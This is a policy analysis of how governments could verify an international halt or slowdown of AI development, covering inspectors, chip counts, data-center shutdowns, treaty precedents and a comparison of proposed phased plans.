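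The low-trust draft describes a design meant to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. Each side would treat any chip made outside its own country as untrustworthy, so a sample would run on several different machines in a sealed room at the operator's site, and the machines would compare their results. Read strictly, this rule would exclude most American AI chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

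The draft's fallback is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. The draft presents this as an option for later, if the technique matures.

One government could build and test a sealed room like this before any negotiations, but the other government would still have to accept the design. Engineers from both countries could start by rerunning an openly published model together, since there would be no secret weights to protect.

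## Inspectors, seals and shutdowns without new technology

Taps, sealed computer rooms and tamper-proof boxes all need engineering work first, but a government could send people to count chips as soon as the other side let them in. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic largely because they think more access, such as physical inspections of data centers, "can often substitute" for tools that don't exist yet. Harack and colleagues also found that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, even on pessimistic assumptions.

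Physical access works well for checking where the chips are and whether they are switched on. It helps much less with checking what they are computing, because an inspector standing beside a running server learns almost nothing about the calculation.

### Checks that need only access

Scher and Thiergart give their shortest estimate, under one year, to most of the low-technology checks:

| Check | Estimated time | Feasibility | What the check would miss |
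|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and confirming their identity | Under 1 year | High | Chips at other sites |
| Inspectors' cameras inside data centers | Under 1 year | High | What the chips compute |
| Continuous monitoring of gates and fences | Under 2 years | High | Chips that left earlier |
| Satellite photographs and thermal images | Under 1 year | High | Whether a data center holds AI chips |
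| Analysis of power grids | Under 1 year | Medium | Small sites, or sites with hidden generators |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Under 1 year | High | Projects whose staff stay silent |
| Inspection of chip factories | Under 1 year | High | Chips already sold |
| Disconnecting a data center or some of its servers | Under 1 year | High | Undeclared sites |

A timeline of "under one year" could mean two weeks or eleven months. Satellites are already in orbit and most data centers have security cameras, so some of these checks could start almost at once. Scher and Thiergart say governments could begin physical inspections immediately. A foreign inspectorate would take longer, since governments would have to hire its staff and agree on what inspectors may see.

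Ten inspectors could count the chips at a 100,000-chip site in a little over five hours, spending a minute on each of its roughly 3,100 racks. They could then pick 300 positions at random and ask the operator to run a short, timed calculation on the chip in each one, which an empty case or a slower substitute would fail. A sample of that size would very probably detect if 1% of the chips were missing or fake.

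A count can be out of date as soon as the inspectors leave. Between visits, cameras could watch the racks, and numbered seals on the rack doors would show whether anyone had opened them. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to want to install their own cameras instead of relying on the operator's. The operator would want those cameras pointed only at the racks, away from screens and whiteboards.

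Gate monitoring has the longest estimate in the table, although arms control offers a close precedent. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. They were enforcing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

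An AI chip fits in a backpack, so it is much harder to spot than a missile. Data centers also constantly replace broken chips. If 5% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site failed each year, about 14 would need replacing every day, and inspectors would have to match each chip that left with one that arrived. Scher and Thiergart think existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could monitor them.

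### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Satellite photographs can show a data center under construction. Thermal images can show that one is running, since a building full of busy chips stays at about the same temperature day and night. Neither method can distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers, and some data centers look much like other industrial buildings. Intelligence agencies also have ways to detect underground construction, but finding a tunnel doesn't show what it is for.

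Power companies know their largest customers, so a government can find big sites on its own territory by asking. Abroad, it would have to infer them from the grid, and a cheating state could avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that some aircraft carriers have reactors that generate up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts.

People may be easier to track than buildings. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing. Inspectors could check that these people were still at their declared jobs, though many experts would find this intrusive, and a state hiding a project could declare false jobs for them.

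Chip factories are the easiest sites to inspect. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, so stationing thirty inspectors at each, as at Votkinsk, would take fewer than 600 people. The inspectors could audit the stock, interview staff and check that each factory made only what the agreement allowed. A secret factory would need its own supply of specialized machines and materials, which Scher and Thiergart think would be very difficult to build covertly.

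If monitoring raised a suspicion, someone would have to demand an inspection. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states in past treaties have tended not to use their right to challenge a violator that had a powerful ally. They propose that an anomaly in the monitoring data automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to accuse another. An agreement between the United States and China would need something similar, because either government might hesitate to accuse the other publicly.

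### Proving that a data center is off

Without the workload tools, the most convincing evidence that chips aren't training a model is that they have no power.

Disconnecting a site is simple. The operator cuts the main supply and the backup generators, and inspectors seal the switches and read the meters. If the building also houses ordinary servers, such as those that run a hospital's records, the operator could disconnect only the AI chips. These chips need special racks, cooling and network equipment to work, so cameras could confirm that they weren't working, as in Scher and Thiergart's example of AI chips stacked on a table.

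Inspectors would want to see the chips themselves disconnected, because thousands of them could run even when a site's meter reading is low. Suppose a site that normally draws 130 megawatts is allowed to keep drawing 5 for lighting, security and ordinary servers. Those 5 megawatts could run about 3,800 H100s, which would complete roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. That is a tenth of the computation that went into Grok 4 and 50 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement.

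The verifier also has to consider how quickly the owner could start again. If Google broke the seals on the 5 million H100-equivalents it held at the end of 2025, and could get them all to work together, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about three days. Quarterly visits would be too infrequent to stop that, so cameras would have to send pictures constantly.

Removing the servers from their racks would delay a restart further. A site with 100,000 chips has 12,500 eight-chip servers, and if a two-person team could reinstall ten a day, 50 teams would need 25 working days. Locked storage under joint guard would add to the delay. These steps would also make approved services slower to restore, and technicians might damage some machines.

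Expelling the inspectors would itself warn other governments. When North Korea ordered out the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in December 2002, other governments knew at once that something had changed. If a country expelled inspectors while its AI chips were in storage, other governments would have several weeks to respond before a large training run could begin.

### What a shutdown would interrupt

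In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. The number has probably grown since, and it leaves out every other company's products. AI chips also do less visible work, such as ranking search results, translating, recommending videos and detecting fraud. Shutting down all AI chips would affect many people who have never used a chatbot.

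Chip owners would lose money during a shutdown even without counting lost sales. An H100 that costs $30,000 and lasts four years loses about $20 in value a day. For the world's 50 million or so H100-equivalents, that would be about $1 billion a day. The true loss would be smaller, because newer chips cost less for the same computing power, but it would still be very large.

Governments might be able to keep the most widely used services running. If each of the 800 million users asked 20 questions a week and got 500-token answers, the services would have to generate about 13 million tokens per second. That would take about 10,600 H100s at the speed assumed in earlier examples, 10,000 tokens per second for eight chips. Large models, reasoning that users never see, and busy hours might raise this tenfold, to about 100,000 chips, or 0.2% of the world's stock.

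This estimate covers only ordinary conversations, not companies' own systems or AI agents that write software for hours at a time. These might need far more computing, and governments would have to decide which were essential. Still, the estimate suggests that a shutdown could switch off nearly all AI chips without removing the service most people would miss first.

The reserve would need close supervision because it would be large enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in under five months. If it occupied five sites, 150 resident inspectors could watch them around the clock. Slow connections between groups of chips would also make training harder.

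How long the rest stayed shut down would depend largely on the workload tools, which would let the machines run again without reviving the suspicion. If work on recomputation began on the day of the shutdown, Scher and Thiergart's estimate implies a wait of one to five years. Each year of research done beforehand would shorten that wait. Engineers who work on verification now are therefore mostly reducing the burden of a halt, because a government willing to bear the full burden could already carry out a halt that others would believe.

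### Inspectors inside the AI companies

Some people think data centers would not have to shut down at all. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine hardware, and read but not alter the companies' messages, code and records of computing jobs.

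Much of this information already exists. The article claims that most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, and log experiments to keep track of their chips. Inspectors could have AI agents search these records for possible violations, then investigate the suspicious cases themselves. The article argues that this would be enough to enforce detailed rules, including limits on AI systems that do AI research, which can't be enforced with power meters and chip counts.

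The technical tools are hard to build because they must preserve secrecy, which the proposal would give up. AI Frontiers argues that little would be lost, since employees change jobs, companies publish research, and foreign spies can probably steal the rest. But a government that fears theft may not want to make it easier, especially if its companies are ahead, and military projects would be even harder to open.

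The records also come from the company under inspection. An employee who trained a forbidden model would have to hide the job from colleagues, managers and the logging system, which seems difficult. But a company and government cheating together could run the forbidden work on other machines and keep it out of the logs and the offices that inspectors visited. Inspectors would then need to show that the logs covered nearly all of the company's computing, which recomputation and compute accounting are meant to do.

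Whole-Lab Inspection therefore looks strongest for checking companies that the inspecting government does not control, and for making a state's secret project bigger and riskier to run. Even a state would find it hard to fabricate months of plausible messages and code for several hundred researchers. But a rival that feared a secret project on the scale of 2% of a large company's chips would probably still not trust inspection alone.

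### How many inspectors a halt would need

The number of inspectors needed depends mainly on the size of the smallest site they must visit. The 86 data centers on Epoch AI's map are a minimum, since they hold less than half of the world's AI compute. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers larger than 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 7,700 H100s. Many of those 500 have few AI chips, but companies have also built many more data centers since then. There are thousands or tens of thousands of data centers larger than 1 megawatt.

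If each visit takes an inspector five working days, including travel and writing the report, an inspector who can spend 100 days a year on visits could take part in 20 of them.

| Sites | Visits to each site per year | People per team | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 4 | 5 | 86 |
| 500 | 4 | 5 | 500 |
| 500 | 12 | 10 | 3,000 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 5 | 5,000 |

A halt would plausibly need about 100 to 5,000 inspectors, and 500 to 3,000 seems reasonable for one that covers the larger sites. Permanent teams would raise the number quickly, since 30 resident inspectors at each of the 86 mapped sites would be 2,580 people.

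Existing inspectorates are at the low end of this range or below it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. Both bodies rely on cameras, seals and declarations for much of their other monitoring. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly.

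Low pay could make it hard to recruit inspectors. The same article puts IAEA and OPCW salaries at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. It adds that the OPCW loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years of service. But a halt based on counting chips and sealing switches would mostly need electricians, data-center technicians and interpreters, who cost much less. Whole-Lab Inspection, by contrast, would need people who could recognize a suspicious experiment.

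Even high salaries for inspectors would be affordable. Paying 5,000 of them $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, about what the owners of idle chips would lose in two and a half days by the estimate above.

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so Chinese inspectors would have much more to inspect than American inspectors would. The US government would mostly need escorts for the Chinese teams.

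### How the INF inspectors got started in seven months

When President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on December 8, 1987, the United States had no agency to carry out the treaty's inspections. The Defense Department created the On-Site Inspection Agency on January 26, 1988, and it began work in February with about 40 people in temporary offices in Washington. The first American team landed in Moscow on July 1, less than seven months after the signing.

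By then the agency had trained 20 teams of up to ten people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections*. It had opened field offices in Frankfurt and near Tokyo, where the teams gathered before flying to the Soviet Union. Each team had 24 hours at a site to count the missiles and equipment and compare the counts with the Soviet declaration.

The agency had to finish 133 initial inspections within 60 days, or nearly seven per team, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives a first-year total of more than 230. The Americans also had to receive Soviet inspectors. Over a longer period, they conducted 452 inspections and escorted 270 foreign teams, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

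At the pace of those first 60 days, 20 teams could visit the 86 mapped AI data centers in about six weeks. Visiting 500 sites would take 20 teams seven and a half months, or 75 teams about two months.

Several things made this speed possible. The agency used Air Force planes and borrowed officers from the armed forces, including Russian linguists, former military attachés in Moscow and people who had served in missile units. The treaty listed the sites, and the governments owned most of them or controlled access. In June the agency rehearsed a Soviet visit at a missile depot in Alabama, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities* reported.

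The ideas behind the inspections were older than the agency. Toivanen (2017), in *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, found that the technical work behind the treaty's verification methods came before negotiators raised the subject. The methods were therefore available when Soviet politics changed. It took seven months to hire people and organize flights, but others had already worked out what the inspectors should do.

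Some of that preparation has been done for AI. The low-technology checks resemble what nuclear and chemical inspectors already do, and Scher and Thiergart have listed many of the procedures. But nobody has agreed on a list of sites or on how an inspector should confirm that a chip is genuine. The US government could rehearse both in an American data center without asking China.

### Slower starts at the chemical and nuclear inspectorates

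The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. This four-year gap is a poor measure of how long it takes to train inspectors, because the convention could take effect only 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, which happened in October 1996. A preparatory commission in The Hague used part of the wait to recruit and train staff, so the OPCW could begin inspections soon after the convention took effect.

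Inspectors took longer to get into private companies in the United States. In October 1998, Congress passed the law that let OPCW inspectors into American chemical plants, and industry inspections began in 2000, about three years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. This is a worrying precedent for AI, because private companies own most American data centers. The US government would need similar legal powers before Chinese inspectors could enter, unless the companies agreed to let them in.

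The IAEA had existed for 13 years when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, but each country without nuclear weapons still had to negotiate its own inspection agreement with the agency. The treaty allowed 180 days for talks to start and 18 months for them to finish, and many countries took longer.

| Inspectorate | Signing to entry into force | Main legal delay | Staff preparation |
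|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, United States | 6 months | Ratification by two countries | About 5 months, during ratification |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 4 years 3 months | Ratification by 65 countries | During the wait |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 year 8 months | Separate agreements with each country | Agency already existed |

In all three cases, the slowest part was legal. A halt between two governments would avoid most of the delay that comes with having many members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states inspected each other in 95% of the bilateral cases they examined, an arrangement that doesn't require setting up an international organization first. The researchers would still prefer a new international body for AI, modeled partly on the OPCW, because a neutral inspectorate's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The two governments could start with their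 own inspectors and create such a body later.

### The first AI inspections

In a forecast posted on an online forum around 2023, the author guessed that the first AI inspections would come about six months after governments set up an inspectorate, and described this figure as based on intuition. The author expected full oversight to take six to twelve months, and thought that preparation and help from companies might cut the time needed to begin proper enforcement to between one and three months.

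Under the INF Treaty, the On-Site Inspection Agency carried out its first inspection just over five months after it was created. It could draw on a large pool of military staff, but it also had to prepare for visits to several countries at once. Six months to a first inspection therefore looks realistic for two governments that have settled the terms, but somewhat optimistic if American companies go to court to keep foreign inspectors out.

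One to three months would be possible only if the inspectors were already hired, trained and equipped with a list of sites on the day of the agreement. That means paying several hundred people before anyone knows whether they will be needed. At $130,000 each, 500 inspectors would cost $65 million a year.

After their first inspection, the INF teams still needed two months to visit every site on the list, and the two countries had three years to destroy the missiles. For an AI shutdown, inspectors could confirm within about eight months that the largest declared sites had shut down if they started from nothing, and perhaps within three months if they had prepared. Smaller sites would take longer, and the search for undeclared chips could go on for as long as the halt lasted.

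## How phased plans schedule verification

A phased plan for AI would introduce restrictions and checks in a stated order, as the INF Treaty did, so governments could start with what they can already verify.

Four recent proposals start with different steps. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, centers on a ban on large training runs. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, starts with a pause on all new training. In August 2026, IFP proposed building the checks first and slowing AI research only if it crossed a danger threshold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies begin by letting in outside evaluators.

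| Plan | First restriction | Checks relied on at that date | Checks added later | Stated times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | No new training runs above 10^24 FLOP | Searches for chips, tracking from the factory, inspectors, declarations, whistleblowers | Devices on chips and reruns of declared work, once they exist | The halt could last decades |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | No new training runs at all, from 2029 | Public declarations of chip purchases and sales, inspectors | Devices that detect training, then open research | 1–2 years to develop the technology; research restarts in 2030 |
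| IFP's recommendations | Less automated AI research, if it crosses a threshold | Whatever the preparation has produced by then | Measures prepared with China | Some company leaders expect full automation of AI research by 2028 |
| Amodei's three steps | None in the first step | Evaluators inside companies | Industry coordination, then global cooperation | Anthropic committed to the first step in September 2026 |

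The hardwired pause would also begin while ordinary chips were still in use. Governments could start any of these plans with a full shutdown, which inspectors can confirm without new technology.

### MIRI's claim that an agreement would work today

Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be "technically sufficient" to forestall superintelligence if governments implemented it today. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of verification tools needed years of research. Both claims can be true if the agreement can start without most of those tools.

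*Article VII* of a related draft treaty, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists methods that verifiers might use at declared sites, including inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, operators' declarations, and measurements of power, heat and network activity. It also lists devices on the chips and reruns of declared work at an international facility. A technical secretariat would choose among these methods and update its choice. Governments could therefore start with inspectors, cameras and meters, and add the harder tools when engineers finished them.

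But until recomputation or something like it was ready, the coalition couldn't confirm that a large site was keeping to the ceiling unless the chips were switched off or the links between them were cut.

This matters less if the aim is to prevent superintelligence rather than to catch every violation. The ceiling is one five-hundredth of the computation that went into Grok 4, so a run ten times over it would still use only 2% as much. But the margin shrinks as algorithms improve. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the ceiling allows. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and Thiergart cite, a run at the ceiling could match R1 about 15 months after its release, around April 2026.

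Scher and colleagues qualify their claim with a similar warning that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. They expect that the longer governments wait, the more likely it becomes that AI systems will speed up AI research, hardware will spread, and the chip supply chain will become less concentrated. By "today" they also meant November 2025. The world's computing capacity has since grown about 2.6-fold, so a search that started now would have to cover far more chips.

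One appendix to the draft sets out stages by which governments could move gradually from the present situation to the full agreement, and another suggests what different actors could do immediately. How long an early stage could last depends on who has joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

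The INF inspectors needed about six months between signing and their first visit. A six-month American pause could therefore just about last long enough for inspectors to start work, but engineers couldn't build much in that time. A couple of years would be enough for registries, cameras and perhaps a simple device on existing chips, but recomputation could take longer by the upper estimates.

The agreement also restricts research that leads toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. The second category would presumably include methods for training large models across scattered small sites. Governments would enforce these limits through legal bans, interviews and whistleblowers, all of which could start on the first day. It is uncertain how well these measures would work, because a few researchers can do theoretical work with little equipment.

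### The first year of Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario that runs year by year from 2027 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, and its writers put the chance that governments will follow it at between 3% and 15%. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese consulting firm, sets out the schedule from the scenario and its supplements.

In 2029 the US president proposes a deal and China accepts. Owners of large data centers and their suppliers publish their major purchases and sales, starting with companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. Analysts in many countries compare the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training runs stop, but companies may keep running the models they have. Meanwhile, technicians fit each side's data centers with devices that check whether anyone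 is training a model.

Within a year, governments account for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Those figures imply a world stock of 280 million H100-equivalents, between five and six times today's. The industry would reach that stock in late 2028 at its recent rate of growth. The governments can't trace about 1% of sales to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had retired the chips. Investigators later find half of the missing compute in data centers that show up in satellite images. To find the other half, the governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

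Summaries of the plan often report that governments could track 98.5% of existing chips. Hamamoto traces this number to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and rewrote some sections of the scenario. In the scenario, each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the deal, provided the United States did its part competently. Alexander's figure leaves 1.5% untracked, slightly above that range, so it is a slightly more cautious version of the same estimate.

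Even 1% would be a lot of hardware by then. At the efficiency assumed in earlier examples, 2.8 million H100-equivalents could repeat Grok 4's training run in about five days. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculated that a country secretly using 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because it would also have to do the research that leads from such a model to superintelligence. This is one reason the plan lasts about ten years and doesn't try to halt AI development indefinitely.

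The estimate of one to two years for the monitoring technology also comes from Alexander. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, he attributes the technology to the scenario's verification supplement and mentions that he had recently recommended grants to organizations working on it, so he knows something about the field but also has a reason to be optimistic about it.

The scenario's schedule depends on somebody paying to develop the verification technology before there is a treaty. Technicians are already installing it in 2029, the year the leaders agree to the deal, and AI research restarts in 2030. If development takes one to two years, work started after the agreement would finish in 2030 or 2031, while work started in July 2026, when the scenario appeared, would have finished between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

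Verification would also require a large number of devices. If the average AI chip in 2029 does the work of four H100s, the world would have 70 million chips, or about 970,000 racks of 72. A team that equipped five racks a day could finish 1,250 in a working year, so equipping them all in a year would take nearly 800 teams. Finding the technicians looks possible. Manufacturing would be harder, because factories would have to start making close to a million devices before the deal, without knowing whether anybody would buy them.

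Until the technicians reached a site, the pause there would depend on declarations and visits. Starting with the largest sites would shorten that period for most of the world's compute.

After 2030 the checks change, because companies may train models again under a joint limit. Almost all AI research becomes public, so rival companies and outside auditors can see how each new model was made. The governments also favor bigger data centers over better algorithms, because officials can switch off a data center but cannot recall a leaked algorithm. Chips move to licensed sites that auditors from the other country can inspect. These sites have network connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades.

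As a last resort, the plan would have China build its new data centers in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, where each country's hardware would be exposed to the other's army. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its machines rather than let the rival seize them.

### Objections to Plan A's checks

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the plan moves much too quickly. He says the AI Futures Project itself acknowledges that core work on physical inspection, large-scale monitoring and other essentials is either "not started or not on track". Yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

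Three years is possible by the estimates in earlier sections, but recomputation alone might take five, and the scenario allows little time for a failed test or a redesign. Alexander's one to two years probably describes a case where well-funded teams start early and nothing goes badly wrong.

Friedman also disputes supporters' claim that the system would be "trustless". Each government would still have to trust the other's first declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. He thinks a more credible plan would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. He notes that the AI Futures Project itself estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

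The project's scenario also seems to treat access as crucial. In one of its worse alternatives to Plan A, the American president fails to negotiate a deal with China because China insists on checking compliance itself and the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centers. Verification devices could not save that deal because nobody would be there to install them.

Detection speed becomes a problem later in the schedule. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson worries that violations might take days to detect. With AI systems as good as human experts, a country that broke the deal might finish a rapid burst of AI-driven research before anyone reacted. It might also copy its models and discoveries elsewhere just before the other side destroyed its data centers. It could use millions of these AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring,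 so he proposes that AI systems everywhere have safeguards that block this work.

His objection is weaker for the 2029 pause, when most research would still depend on human teams and large training runs. By the mid-2030s, though, a check with weekly results would be too slow. Tools good enough to start Plan A would have to improve a great deal while it was running.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that the plan gives a lot of detail on making compute use visible to governments but has no decision procedures. If inspectors reported a suspicious training run, the two countries could still disagree about whether it broke the rules or what to do about it. The MIRI draft at least begins to address this, with a council led by the United States and China that would govern the agreement.

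Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects some critics' comparison of chip tracking to a "global panopticon". The reporting threshold supports that reply, since a company would only have to report its AI hardware once it had about $18 million worth. Ordinary computer owners would notice nothing, but employees and customers of large AI companies might, depending on how much of the machines' activity inspectors could see.

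Commenters on AI Futures Project's announcement raised an older worry that researchers might discover an algorithm so efficient that a modest amount of hardware would be enough. One proposed legal limits on sharing such ideas. Others replied that Plan A already tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Inspectors under MIRI's plan would look for people doing forbidden research, whereas Plan A's would look for research that people had failed to publish.

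*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Zvi, collects responses from supporters and critics. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped write the scenario, thinks the plan is "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation", because verification and strong transparency would achieve much of the benefit by themselves. This is plausible for the declarations, which are useful even if a few companies are late, but less so for the training pause, because checking only half the data centers leaves the other half free to train. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that the plan would work as written but thinks that attempting it might persuade leaders to choose a complete halt.

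The order of the steps may also be changing. According to an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director, now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. The project published tentative proposals for domestic rules in August 2026, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on September 30.

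Domestic rules would need much less verification at the start, because a government can send its own officials into its own companies' data centers and punish executives who lie. Among other measures, Kokotajlo's interviewers list a rule that companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and development. For a company with 5 million H100-equivalents, the 20% would be a million, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks, so the rule would slow research but not stop it.

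It would also work with rough measurements. If the regulator's figures were off by one percentage point, that company could use an extra 50,000 H100-equivalents for research, putting it 5% over the limit. Under a training ban, the same error would let the company complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in under ten months.

### Building the checks before deciding

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It left the decision to use those means for later. The signatories believed that their companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would be dangerous.

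IFP examined the letter's claims in its August report. It saw evidence that automation was advancing quickly, but less evidence about how much that would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be. It warned that a decision to slow the frontier "should not be taken lightly", since better AI could bring economic growth and new medicines. It also worried that a government without a plan might respond to an accident with a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centers.

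IFP proposes that experts specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to serving customers, developing applications or making AI safer. IFP adds that even slowed automated research might improve AI much faster than companies do today.

No restriction would apply on the first day, so no checks would have to be ready by then. But the checks needed later might be harder than those for a training ban. An AI system doing research writes code, plans experiments and analyzes results, all of which is inference. A device that distinguishes training from inference would not show whether the system was working for a customer or helping to build its successor. Verifiers would need to learn something about the purpose of the work, which they could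 do by recomputing samples or placing inspectors inside the company.

IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to lead an AI Verification Consortium with industry. The consortium would build prototypes and coordinate the testbeds, prizes and verifiable data center that IFP recommends. IFP also wants the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, and the National Science Foundation to fund verification research. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's cooperation, which would be useful even if negotiations never began.

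Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* presents IFP's recommendations as cheap or useful in other ways if automated AI research turns out to be harmless. IFP proposes at least $84 million a year for all of CAISI's work.

Preparation could still finish too late. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that their companies will fully automate AI research by 2028, while the research organization METR used a simple model to estimate that more than 99% of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. If work on recomputation had begun when IFP's report appeared, the tools would be ready between August 2027 and August 2031, based on Scher and Thiergart's range. They would probably be ready before AI research is automated on METR's timetable, but might not be on the companies'.

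### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's essay proposes embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, then having the industry coordinate its pace, and finally seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to a September 2026 report by the news agency ANI.

The first step needs office space, contracts and skilled people, but no new hardware. It also restricts nothing, so a company can accept it without worrying about falling behind rivals. Evaluators could test models before release and see how much computing power went into research, if their contracts gave them access.

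Embedded evaluators would provide weaker evidence to a foreign government. The companies would choose whom to admit and might be able to end the arrangement, and Beijing may not trust an evaluator whom Anthropic trusts. Embedded evaluators could therefore support coordination between companies more easily than coordination between states. By Amodei's third step, governments would need either their own inspectors, as in Whole-Lab Inspection, or the devices and trusted data center that Harack and colleagues described.

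The experience could still shorten that later work. Evaluators who had spent a year inside a company would know which records it keeps, how complete they are and which questions staff can't answer without exposing secrets. Treaty designers have had little chance to learn this.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

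A channel of this kind lets governments warn each other about an accident, but it doesn't show either side what the other's chips are doing. Officials could also discuss verification through it, and IFP recommended that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

In the United States, six technology companies signed a White House accord on September 29 that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its auditors resemble Amodei's embedded evaluators more than the inspectors in MIRI's draft or Plan A.

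Congress has come closer to requiring a specific check, through the Chip Security Act's rules on locating exported chips. A government-funded red team is testing Lucid Computing's servers, a small example of public spending on the technology itself.

None of these steps involves engineers from both countries examining the same equipment, which neither country can do alone. If joint work began in January 2027 and took the one to two years that Alexander gives for Plan A's technology, it would finish between January 2028 and January 2029, just in time for the scenario's pause. If it took the five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues allowed, it would finish in January 2032, about three years after the pause was due to begin.

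## Must the tools exist before political will arrives?

Engineers could work on verification before any government decides to halt AI development, and many people who favor a halt think they have to. MIRI researchers wrote in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that the infrastructure "must be developed before it is needed". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark agreed in issue 421 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that society currently could not stop the creation of superintelligence even if it wanted to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the missing ability an "Off Switch". Governments would build the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide, and use them only if they judged it necessary.

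The argument for an early start has four premises:

1. Rivals will keep a halt only if they can check on each other.
2. Checks good enough for a lasting halt take years to build.
3. Less time than that will separate political will from the danger.
4. Money, emergency powers and AI engineers can't shorten the wait enough.

If all four are true, a government that waits for political will before it starts building will finish too late.

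### Whether rivals have to check on each other

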